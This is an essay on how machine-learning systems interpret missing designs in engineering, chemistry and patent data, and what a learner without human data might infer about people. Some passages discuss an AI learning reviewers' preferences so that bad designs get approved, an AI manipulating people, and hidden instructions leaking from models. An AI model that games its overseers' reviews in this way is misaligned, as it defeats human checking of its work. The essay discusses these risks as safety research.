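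Builders also choose their prototypes, usually making only what seems likely to work and to please somebody, so a design that never appears among them may still be possible. Colchicine damaged the frogs' feet without any such selection. The chemists who ran reactions under random conditions came closer to Alberch's experiment, because a computer chose conditions that people had been avoiding.

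## What do machine-learning systems make of gaps in design data?

Programs that learn from existing designs are rarely trained on anything like Alberch's malformed frogs, because their data mostly contain what makers built and kept. How they treat a gap therefore depends on an assumption that their developers built in, which differs among three common kinds of system.

| Kind of system | How it treats a gap | Built-in assumption |
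|---|---|---|
| Generative model of existing designs | Gives it a low probability | New designs should resemble existing ones |
| Predictor of which materials chemists can make | Leaves it unlabelled | The reported compounds are a random sample of those that chemists could make |
| Patent map | Offers it as an opportunity | Somebody could fill it and would benefit |

### Learning from invalid designs

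A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data. A model trained on the bicycles on sale will rarely produce a recumbent, and the low probability it gives to recumbents does not show whether they are rare because of a rule, their price or their handling. A generative model can also produce designs that are missing from the data because they are invalid. In *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (2023), Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues trained a standard model on 30,000 valid ship hulls, and only about 6% of the hulls it produced were valid.

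Their remedy is to train on invalid designs as well. They start from a generative adversarial network, which has two parts. A generator produces designs, a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator learns to fool the discriminator. Earlier methods lumped invalid designs together with the generator's output. Regenwetter and colleagues gave the discriminator three separate classes. Its ideal score for "valid" is:

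p_valid(x) ÷ (p_valid(x) + p_invalid(x) + p_generated(x))

Dividing the "valid" score by the "invalid" score gives p_valid ÷ p_invalid, where each p is how common design x is in that class. The discriminator therefore learns the boundary between valid and invalid designs. Regenwetter and colleagues also rewarded the generator for variety, because a model that avoids invalid designs may otherwise keep producing the same few safe ones.

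In a simple test with points on a plane, a model trained on 16,000 valid points put 11.9% of its output in forbidden areas, compared with 2.0% for a model trained on 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid points. In eight of 12 engineering problems, the full method produced significantly fewer invalid designs than the standard model. It barely reduced the share of invalid ship hulls, which remained at 92% even though the training data included 20,000 invalid hulls.

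The kind of invalid example also matters. In a test on load-bearing structures, which must form a single connected piece, 28% of the structures produced by one of the earlier methods were invalid when its negative examples were good structures with loose specks added, compared with 16% when they were another generative model's mistakes. Those mistakes were probably closer to being valid, so a builder's near miss may likewise be more informative than an absurd design.

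But the label "invalid" does not identify a cause. In the 12 engineering problems, a bicycle frame is invalid if one of its tubes has a negative thickness, which is a contradiction. A concrete beam is invalid if it breaks an American Concrete Institute safety requirement, which the institute could change. A car is invalid if a side impact would exceed limits for a crash dummy, and those limits depend on what a human body can withstand and how much risk regulators accept.

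In another problem, whether a combination of density, strength and stiffness is valid depends partly on a chart of known materials. A combination can therefore become a negative example because no known material has it. The method also has little evidence where the data contain neither valid nor invalid designs, as is usual for designs nobody has tried.

Some later systems use more detail than a single label. *GLUE* (2025) calls invalid examples a partial remedy and cites evidence that models do better when their training also includes scores from formulas or simulations. *MiDShip* (2026) checks the structure of ships' cargo holds against 25 constraints. Its 6,020 random designs broke 13 on average, and none met all 25. A search that started from 25 near misses produced 496 designs, and 65% of them met every constraint.

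*GenISys* (2026) treats low cost as a target separate from the engineering constraints. Its model produced 9.0% more ship designs that met both than a standard diffusion model. Separate checks let an engineer see whether a design fails on cost or on strength. However, people wrote the checks, so the systems did not learn from the gaps why designs were missing.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

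Chemists seldom publish their failures, so most programs that predict which materials can be made have no reliable negative examples. They learn instead from *positive and unlabelled data*. Compounds that chemists have reported are positive, and the rest are unlabelled, because some may simply not have been tried. *Bridging the Synthesizability Gap in Perovskites* (2025) describes a common procedure. The program trains a classifier on all the positives and an equal number of random unlabelled compounds, which it temporarily treats as negative. It repeats this with new random batches and averages the scores.

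To interpret the scores, an observer has to consider how compounds come to be reported. For any kind of compound:

share reported = share that can be made × k

Here k is the share of makeable compounds that chemists have made and reported. Most methods assume that the positives, in this case the reported compounds, are *selected completely at random*, according to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), so k is the same for every kind of compound. The share of compounds that can be made is then the share reported divided by k, as *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains.

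Even then, the observer needs another assumption to find k. If chemists have reported 10% of every kind of compound, it may be that all the compounds can be made and chemists have reported a tenth of them, or that only a tenth can be made and chemists have reported all of those.

The method can give badly wrong estimates if chemists' habits affect k, the share of makeable compounds that have been reported. Suppose there are two equally large families of compounds, and half of each can be made. Chemists have reported 40% of the makeable compounds in the popular family and 4% in the neglected one, or 20% and 2% of all the compounds in each family. The average k is 22%. Using this average for both families would give an estimate that 91% of the popular family can be made but only 9% of the neglected one. The models trained on chemists' own amine reactions similarly underestimated success under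 unfamiliar conditions.

*Predicting Scale-Up of Metal-Organic Framework Syntheses with Large Language Models* (2026) defends the assumption for predicting whether chemists can make certain porous crystals in bulk. It argues that funding, intended uses and journals' interests mainly determine which groups report large-scale production, and that these factors have little to do with the ingredients or conditions. This seems optimistic because, for example, a grant for capturing carbon dioxide would favour crystals that absorb it.

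A compound's chemistry appears to be closely tied to who studies it. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) trained a program to predict who had published a light-emitting molecule from a description of it. The program picked correctly from 1,000 authors 55% of the time. This doesn't prove that k varies, since specialists could together cover all of chemistry evenly, but it makes random selection less plausible.

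Jablonka also predicted materials' properties using only the guessed authors, journals and dates. This method identified the most heat-resistant tenth of a set of porous crystals with 90.1% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for a model that used the chemistry directly. However, a program that always answered "no" would also score about 90%. The guessed details did not help predict the capacity of battery materials.

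In *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction*, Park and Walsh (2026) present ChronoSyn, a model that learns which compositions chemists have reported and in what order. When each version of the model was allowed to mark 8.1% of unreported compositions as makeable, adding dates raised the share of reported compositions it recognised from 47.0% to 52.4%. With shuffled dates, the share was 48.4%, so most of the gain came from the real dates.

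They also trained the model on compositions reported up to 2018 and had it rank candidates for later discovery. Seven of its top 100 appeared in later reports, compared with three for the model without dates and about three for random choice. This helps predict what chemists will report next, but a model can do that well by learning which subjects are fashionable.

ChronoSyn gave higher scores to unreported compositions that resembled recent discoveries than to those that resembled old ones (0.34 against 0.20 on average). Park and Walsh suggest that chemists have had longer to search the older areas, so whatever is still missing there is more likely to be hard to make. This is a good reason to take a gap more seriously if chemists did search around it. But the recent group is also rich in elements used in modern battery research, and Park and Walsh acknowledge that their model may give low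 scores to workable compounds in neglected areas.

### Checking the predictions against physics

Without compounds confirmed to be unmakeable, researchers can check only how many known compounds a model classes as makeable, and a model that classed everything as makeable would get a perfect score. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* therefore checked four models' predictions against calculated energies for 2,673 computer-generated compounds. Of these, 679 were more than 0.2 eV per atom above the convex hull, where a successful synthesis would be exceptional. Three of the models classed 39%, 56% and 66% of the 679 as makeable.

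The fourth model, SynthNN, rejected the most unstable compounds but accepted only 25% of the 136 that the calculation found stable. Its developers had used invented chemical formulas as the unlabelled examples, while the other three models used hypothetical compounds from databases. The study suggests this may help explain the difference in results. If so, how a model classifies a missing compound depends partly on which missing compounds its developers trained it on.

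Records of failures would help. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that more published papers cannot restore what publishing leaves out. It cites a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed reactions chose conditions for new vanadium selenites better than experienced chemists did. But failures can also have many causes. *Beyond Structure* (2026) lists costly or unstable ingredients, extreme conditions and competing reactions among the reasons chemists fail to make computer-designed materials. A single label of "not makeable" would group failures caused by cost with those caused by physics, much as "invalid" does for engineering designs.

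### Patent gaps as opportunities

Patent analysts look for gaps they hope to fill. *Translate patent vacancies into human-readable texts* (2025) presents a system that describes what might belong in a gap, and applies it to 17,616 patents on LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. A language model turns each patent's abstract into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar abstracts. A second network learns to compress each list into two coordinates and to rebuild the list from them. The system then lays a grid over the resulting map and finds the vacant cells. For each one, it generates the list of numbers that would belong there and converts it into text.

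The study reports that the system can find vacant cells on the map and turn them into readable text. This does not show that the device described would work, that anyone could afford to make it, or that anyone would want it. The system can produce text for any point on the map, including one that corresponds to an impossible sensor. A cell may also be vacant only because of how the network reduced the patents to two dimensions. Later patents could show whether inventors filled the vacant cells, although a patent is weak evidence of demand.

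Miyazawa and Fujii (2026), in *BLANC*, tested whether their system detects gaps they created themselves. The system looks for pairs of themes that often occur together across a patent collection but less often in the patents containing a chosen keyword. The researchers deleted three-quarters of the patents for one established pair at a time and checked whether that pair appeared among the system's top 20 gaps. It did for 34% of the pairs in a collection on artificial intelligence and 27% in a collection on glass. In 191 trials where they deleted patents for a different pair instead, the system never wrongly flagged the original pair.

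This is good evidence that the system responds to the particular patents that are missing, but it cannot be used to determine why they are missing. It also excludes pairs with no remaining examples, because it needs at least one. With the keyword "neural", its top result paired brain-like hardware with networks that communicate in spikes. Patents on this combination were common but tended to use words like "synaptic" and "spike" instead of "neural". Miyazawa and Fujii say that other gaps may come from technical difficulty, weak demand or companies avoiding one another's areas, and that experts have to work out which.

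The researchers suggest that a language model could explain the gaps. In their early trials, commercial models gave plausible explanations, but the researchers have not yet evaluated these systematically. A plausible explanation is weak evidence here, since someone could give a plausible technical reason even for a gap that the researchers created by deleting patents.

### Can language models say why a design is missing?

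No published study appears to have asked language models why particular designs do not exist and compared their answers with known causes, though several studies have tested related abilities.

*Is Large Language Model All You Need to Predict the Synthesizability* (2024) reports that a specially trained language model predicted with 98.6% accuracy whether crystals can be made. However, *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues, 2026) points out that the negative examples used for this figure were 80,000 structures selected by computer, not failed experiments. The score therefore mainly shows that the model can reproduce the computer's selection.

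Van Tilborg and colleagues made their own measurements by trying to make eight oxides under the same 30 sets of conditions. They then showed OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol pairs of recipes for the same oxide and asked it which would give the purer product. It was right 72% of the time. Hiding the names of the oxide and its ingredients reduced this only to 68%, while hiding the temperatures reduced it to 56%. The model seems to have relied mostly on the rule that higher temperatures give purer products.

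Chemistry did matter for one oxide, which formed best at low temperatures. Without the names, the model's accuracy on it fell from 62% to 25%. The model also did worse on the three previously unreported oxides than on the four known ones, but with so few oxides the difference could be due to chance.

*Interpretable physics-informed retrieval-augmented generation language model for end-to-end inorganic crystal synthesis planning* (2026) describes a system that comes closer to giving reasons for gaps. It proposes ways to make a crystal and lists the expected difficulties of each, such as a need for high pressure, with links to published recipes for similar materials. This could help distinguish a compound that needs expensive equipment from one that no known method can produce. But a similar recipe doesn't show that the difficulty is why chemists haven't made the compound.

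The unreported oxides would be good for testing directly whether a model can infer why a design is missing. Van Tilborg and colleagues made one of them at 96% purity, so a model that attributed its absence from the literature to instability would be wrong. Better-known gaps would be less useful because the model may have read the explanation. For example, a model that said the UCI's rules keep recumbents out of races could be repeating a history of cycling rather than inferring the reason.

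## What could a learner that has never met humans infer about them from missing designs?

A learner that had seen only technical data would have to work out for itself why a design is missing, and in doing so it might learn something about people. How much it could infer matters in practice because some AI safety researchers want certain systems to know as little about people as possible.

### The case for AI that knows little about people

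Kumar and Garrabrant, writing as researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety nonprofit), call for more work on systems that don't use *human models*, which are models of what people value or approve of, or of how they think and behave. A system without them might prove theorems or work out how to build materials atom by atom.

Their main reason is that people could check such a system's work more reliably. Suppose an AI proposes transit systems for a new city, and 10% of its candidate designs are good. Reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and mistakenly approve 5% of the bad ones, so an approved design has a 67% chance of being good. If the AI knew what reviewers like and could use that to get 80% of its bad designs approved, that chance would fall to 11%.

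Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If an error reversed a system's goal, they would rather the goal had been about puzzles than about human preferences. A good model of human psychology would also help a faulty system manipulate people. More speculatively, a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, or might act on its own goals. They think modelling people increases the risk of such unwanted agents only slightly, though.

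Kumar and Garrabrant doubt that developers can avoid human models entirely. A transit system is for people, so it is hard to state the task of designing one without describing them. Abstract puzzles also carry some information about whoever set them. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. A catalogue of devices seems to fall between the two, because people chose everything in it, even if it never mentions them.

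### How people read makers from objects

People routinely draw conclusions about makers from what they make. In *Detecting social transmission in the design of artifacts via inverse planning*, Hurwitz, Brady and Schachner asked 108 adults to judge whether one builder had copied another. Each builder had joined a handle to a rod to make a tool for pressing a button inside a box. The handles differed only in colour. One box had a round hole that every rod fitted, while the other had a star-shaped hole that only one rod fitted.

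Two builders who use the same rod may have copied, or they may have had little choice. For the rod alone, Hurwitz and colleagues' model gives:

chance of copying, given matching rods = c(1 − e) ÷ [c(1 − e) + (1 − c) ÷ R]

Here c is the chance of copying before anyone sees the tools, e is the chance that a copyist ends up with a different rod, and R is the number of rods that work. The values that best fitted people's answers were 9% for c and 10% for e. A match raises the chance of copying from 9% to 47% if ten rods work, but only to 15% if two work. If only one rod works, the chance after a match is about 8%.

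The participants reasoned in much the same way. When the rods matched, they inferred copying 52.8% of the time for the round hole and 21.5% for the star-shaped one. The shape of the hole made no difference when the handles matched, since every handle worked with both boxes. People also considered how many parts the builders could choose from. When the tools were identical and the hole was round, 33% inferred copying if the builders had two rods and two handles, and 83% did if they had ten of each. Only 18 people judged each combination, so the individual percentages are rough, but the model accounted for 75% of the variation across all combinations.

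In an earlier experiment, Schachner, Brady and colleagues, in *Intuitive archeology*, showed 48 students pairs of toy train tracks. A model in which builders prefer short routes accounted for 93% of the variation in the students' judgements, compared with 69% for a model based only on how similar the tracks looked. *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts* reports similar reasoning in children. Those aged 7 to 9 inferred copying less often when the matching designs were efficient, and those aged 4 and 5 inferred it less often when few designs were possible.

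In *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*, Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments on how children separate costs from rewards. The 96 children, aged 5 and 6, saw what somebody chose. They could infer what the person found difficult if they knew what the person liked, and vice versa, but they needed information about one to infer the other. Economists similarly use a product's expected profit to put limits on its fixed cost.

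However, everyone in these experiments already knew a lot about people. Hurwitz and colleagues suggest that people work out how they would have built an object themselves, then reason backwards to the maker's goals. A learner that had never met humans could calculate which rods fit a star-shaped hole and count the alternatives. But it would need some other way to learn that the builders wanted to press the button, or that one of them might look at the other's work.

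### The inference, premise by premise

Imagine a learner trained on physics, chemistry and engineering, along with a catalogue of devices and their specifications. It knows that somebody makes and uses the devices, but nothing in its data describes a human being. To learn about people from a missing design, it needs four premises:

1. The gap is not due to chance or poor records.
2. Physics allows the design.
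3. Cost does not explain the gap.
4. What remains is a fact about humans.

Even if the first three premises are true, the learner may learn very little from the fourth. Makers may never have thought of the design, or may be following a standard that nobody now has a reason to keep. These are in a sense facts about humans, but they don't show what people want or what their bodies can do.

#### Sound above 20 kHz

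Most equipment for recording and playing music handles frequencies up to about 20 kHz and not much higher. Chance is a poor explanation, because if a tenth of audio designs would go well beyond 20 kHz when nothing prevented it, there would be only a 0.5% chance that none of 50 independent designs did. But many products follow the same few standards, so the learner would have to look for designs with separate origins.

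The same catalogue includes cleaning baths that work at about 40 kHz and medical scanners that work at several million hertz, so physics allows higher frequencies. Cost is harder to rule out. A digital recording needs at least two samples for each cycle of its highest frequency, so doubling the frequency limit doubles the amount of data, which mattered for the first compact discs in 1982. Storage has since become thousands of times cheaper, yet most music still comes at sampling rates of 44.1 or 48 kHz. This is decent evidence against cost as the explanation, although compatibility with older equipment could also have kept the rates from rising.

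The learner could then infer that higher frequencies matter very little to the equipment's users. Perhaps they can't hear these frequencies, or perhaps they dislike them. The way designers treat unwanted noise helps to settle this. The Super Audio CD format shifts much of its noise above 20 kHz, and many power supplies switch on and off more than 20,000 times a second, because a lower rate would produce an irritating whine. Designers would hardly put noise where listeners could hear it and disliked it, so the listeners probably can't hear these frequencies. This evidence comes from existing designs, and the learner could not have got it from the missing ones alone.

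The learner might still get the details wrong. A sampling rate of 44.1 kHz implies a hearing limit of 22.05 kHz, but engineers chose that rate because it suited the video recorders on which they stored early digital sound. A dog whistle might suggest that humans can hear higher frequencies, unless the learner realised that it was for another animal. Young people with good hearing can hear up to roughly 20 kHz. Most older adults have a lower limit, but the learner could not tell that from equipment designed for people with the best hearing.

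#### Screens with three primary colours

Light comes in a continuous range of wavelengths, but nearly every colour screen mixes only red, green and blue. More primaries are physically possible. Sharp began selling televisions with an added yellow in 2010, and the Landsat 8 satellite records 11 bands of wavelengths. Cost could explain why screens don't have 30 primaries, since each one makes a screen more expensive. But two would be cheaper than three, and two-colour screens are also rare. The learner could infer that a third primary adds a lot for whoever looks at the screen and that a fourth adds little.

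Most people's eyes have three types of colour receptor, so three well-chosen primaries can match most of the colours they see. But the learner's evidence would also fit viewers with four types who wouldn't pay extra for a fourth primary, so it supports "at least three types of receptor" better than "exactly three".

Convention is another possible explanation. Cameras, image files and broadcasts usually carry three values for each point, so a screen with a fourth primary receives no separate signal for it. The learner shouldn't count these formats and devices as independent evidence, because engineers designed them to work together. Colour printing is a better check because it works by absorbing light instead of emitting it. It also uses three coloured inks, but printers usually add black to save ink and make text darker, so a learner that counted all the inks would get four.

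#### Steps and door handles

Most stair steps are about 15 to 20 cm high, and most door handles are about a metre above the floor. These patterns hold across too many buildings in too many places to be chance. Steps of 5 or 50 cm are physically possible. Taller steps would be cheaper, since a staircase can climb 2.7 m with 15 steps of 18 cm or 6 steps of 45 cm, and the steeper one takes up less floor. A handle costs the same to fit at 1 m as at 2 m. Cost is therefore easier to rule out here than for audio equipment or screens.

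Building codes are harder to rule out as an explanation, because many limit step height. People would find 45 cm steps exhausting, so the codes and the human body may each be enough to prevent them. A learner with records of staircases built before any such code could check whether their steps were similar in height to modern ones.

Even then, one measurement fits many bodies. A handle at 1 m could suit a tall user whose hand rests near that height, or a short one who reaches up. The learner would have to combine the handle's height with measurements from other devices.

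### Are bodies easier to recover than values?

One body affects the dimensions of many devices that otherwise have little to do with each other. The sizes below are typical.

| Feature | Common size | What it suggests about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway | About 2 m high | Usually stands less than 2 m tall |
| Mattress | About 2 m long | Usually lies less than 2 m long |
| Chair seat | About 45 cm high | Has legs that bend roughly 45 cm above the floor |
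| Step | 15 to 20 cm high | Can easily lift a foot that far many times |
| Bicycle crank | About 17 cm long | Can move a foot around a circle 34 cm across |

If each of these sizes were a separate custom, doorways and mattresses would fit the same body only by chance. If an arbitrary custom had a one-in-ten chance of fitting the body inferred from the other devices, three unrelated customs would all fit only one time in 1,000. This assumes that makers did not copy the sizes from one another or design the objects to go together, as they do with tables and chairs.

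Human values can also produce the same design in different places. Toilets on trains, in aircraft and in offices nearly all have opaque doors that lock, and a learner might suspect a common cause. But if an arbitrary custom would independently produce such a door half the time in each setting, all three would have one by chance one time in eight. The learner would also have trouble identifying the cause, since the doors would fit a desire for privacy, a dislike of smells or a fear of attack. To measure how much people want something, the learner would usually need instrumental variables that shift desire and availability separately.

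Ambiguity about people's goals also matters less when inferring their bodily limits. People's behaviour could come from a builder who wants to help climbers or from one who wants to trip them but always chooses badly. Either way, the steps suit the same legs. The builder could also have chosen a step height of 18 cm for no reason, but without a body to explain such choices, the learner would have to list every device's dimensions separately. A learner that prefers short descriptions might therefore infer something like a body.

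All this suggests that bodily limits are easier to infer than values, but no study appears to have tested this by training a learner only on devices and then checking what it could infer about their users. There is also evidence that models can miss a common cause. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI could match Einstein's breakthroughs, describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. A learner might likewise predict the sizes of doorways and mattresses separately without recognizing that both depend on the size of the human body.

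Knowing users' heights would hardly help an AI fool the people who check its work, so Kumar and Garrabrant might not mind if it learned them. But some bodily limits are more sensitive. A learner could infer ways people can be harmed from gas alarms, radiation shields and machine guards, and so learn a good deal about human weaknesses without knowing anything about human values.

### Inferring facts that the training data leave out

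Language models can infer some facts that are never stated in their training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could combine hints scattered across different documents to recover dangerous knowledge that its developers had removed, and they began with harmless facts.

In one test, the researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337" and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict how far and in which direction each lay from other places. Identifying a city requires combining several distances. Every known city in the training data was at least 2,000 km from the coded one, so the model couldn't pick a near neighbour, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so that it couldn't match memorised figures.

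Treutlein and colleagues then asked the model what each code name stood for, without showing it the distances again. Averaged over ten training runs, it gave the right city 56% of the time. It also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries. It had apparently inferred each city's location from about 5,000 statements and connected that location to information from its earlier training.

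In another test, the models learned to predict coin flips. When a model had been trained on a coin that landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, the researchers could tell which coin it was from the model's answers in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for the larger GPT-4. A learner would need at least 122 flips to tell these coins apart with 90% confidence. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write down the function, even one as unusual as x + 883.

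The results were much weaker on harder tasks. The models struggled to define functions that combined multiplication and addition. In the test most like the problem of missing designs, the training examples came from two unnamed functions, and nothing indicated that there were two. GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than its baseline, but did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous. Current models are far more capable, so those failures are weak evidence of what current models could do.

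The distances in the experiments were evidence that something was in a particular place, whereas a missing design is evidence only if the learner expected to see it. GPT-3.5 had also been trained on text about Paris, so it had to match a location to a city already in its training data. A learner that had never met humans would have no existing concept of them to match.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this matters. Wang and colleagues repeated several of these tests on Google's Gemma 3 12B and examined how training had changed it. Often the change amounted to adding nearly the same set of numbers to the model's internal activity, whatever the text. For example, training a model to make cautious choices pushed it towards words like "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages. Wang and colleagues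 suggest that the model already represents the relevant concept and that training pushes the model towards it.

If Wang and colleagues are right, a learner with no concept of humans would find the inference much harder. It might still build a description from ideas it has, such as "a receiver that does not respond above 20 kHz", much as GPT-3.5 could combine addition with an unusual number. Wang and colleagues call their hypothesis "fuzzy", and the ability also depended on how they trained the model. It often identified the hidden cities and functions when they adjusted a single layer, but almost completely failed when they adjusted all of them.

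*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could infer who had produced some text. Imran and colleagues trained it on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of their answers. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. When they then showed GPT-4o sample answers and asked for its name, it could identify Pangolin but struggled with the other two. Seeing Axolotl's answers even made it less likely to say "Axolotl". GPT-4o was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. Similarly, a learner might notice a pattern in devices without being able to say who was responsible for it.

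*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes a method that makes a trained model forget an algorithm, then tests whether the model can work it out again with different amounts of help. A similar experiment could make a model forget what it knows about human hearing, then test whether it can recover that knowledge from specifications for audio equipment. But the model would still know many other facts about people.

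Other researchers train models from scratch on old text. Zhang describes Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, which was trained only on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, to see whether it would arrive at modern physics. One of its outputs described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the right idea, but it mostly failed. Models like this are small compared with the leading ones because there is much less old text to train on. That text also contains a great deal about people, so these models can be used to test whether a model can make discoveries, but not whether it can discover humans.

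### Does removing people leave gaps of its own?

Developers who wanted a model to learn nothing about people would have to filter its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes such filtering for text related to biological threats. The filter first selects documents that contain suspicious terms from a list, then uses a small language model to identify which of them to remove. This second stage needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model.

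Filters miss some unwanted documents and remove harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of unwanted documents but removed over 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. At those rates, removing 8 million of 100 million documents would discard about 4.5 million harmless ones and leave roughly 72,000 unwanted ones. People would be much harder to filter out than biological threats because people come up in almost everything. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents loses good data. It also notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data.

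*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes this problem in a model trained on English text published before 1931. The developers used a program to detect and remove later text, but an early version of the model still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and a larger one learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later facts can get in through wrongly dated documents, or through new introductions and footnotes to old books. Removing traces of people from engineering data would probably be harder, because a design can reflect its users even when no text mentions them.

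Suppose a filter removes every trace of drivers and seats from the drawings of a car. The drawings still show a space about a metre high behind the steering wheel. This space adds weight and air drag and appears to hold nothing. A learner that knew engineers usually avoid such waste could infer that something of about that size belongs there. Developers could remove the car drawings as well, but the learner would then know less about engineering.

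The learner could also infer something from which documents had been removed. If documents about amplifiers survived but none covered what happens after sound leaves a loudspeaker, the learner might guess where the censored subject began. References to missing papers and jumps in page numbers would help it tell a removed document from one that nobody wrote. It would need some idea of what complete data look like, as Flyorov needed to know that journals had once published papers on fission.

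*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports something similar. Even when a model correctly refused to reveal a secret in its instructions, its harmless answers carried some information about the secret. That study concerns leaks of information a model already has, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether a model can learn from the gaps that a filter leaves in its training data.

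Filtering can also mislead the learner. If a filter removed chairs, hearing aids and wheelchairs because their descriptions mention people, the learner might conclude that nobody makes them or that they are physically impossible. The learner can rely on its first premise, that the gap is not due to poor records, only if it knows or can work out what the filter removed.

A model can also pick up information about people after it has been trained on filtered data. To teach their model to follow instructions, Levine and colleagues had a modern AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge its answers. After this training, a smaller version of the model wrote in the style of online lists, which it could not have learned from books of the 1920s. If people rated a technical model's designs during training, the model could similarly learn what its raters like, which is the kind of knowledge that Kumar and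 Garrabrant most wanted to keep from it.
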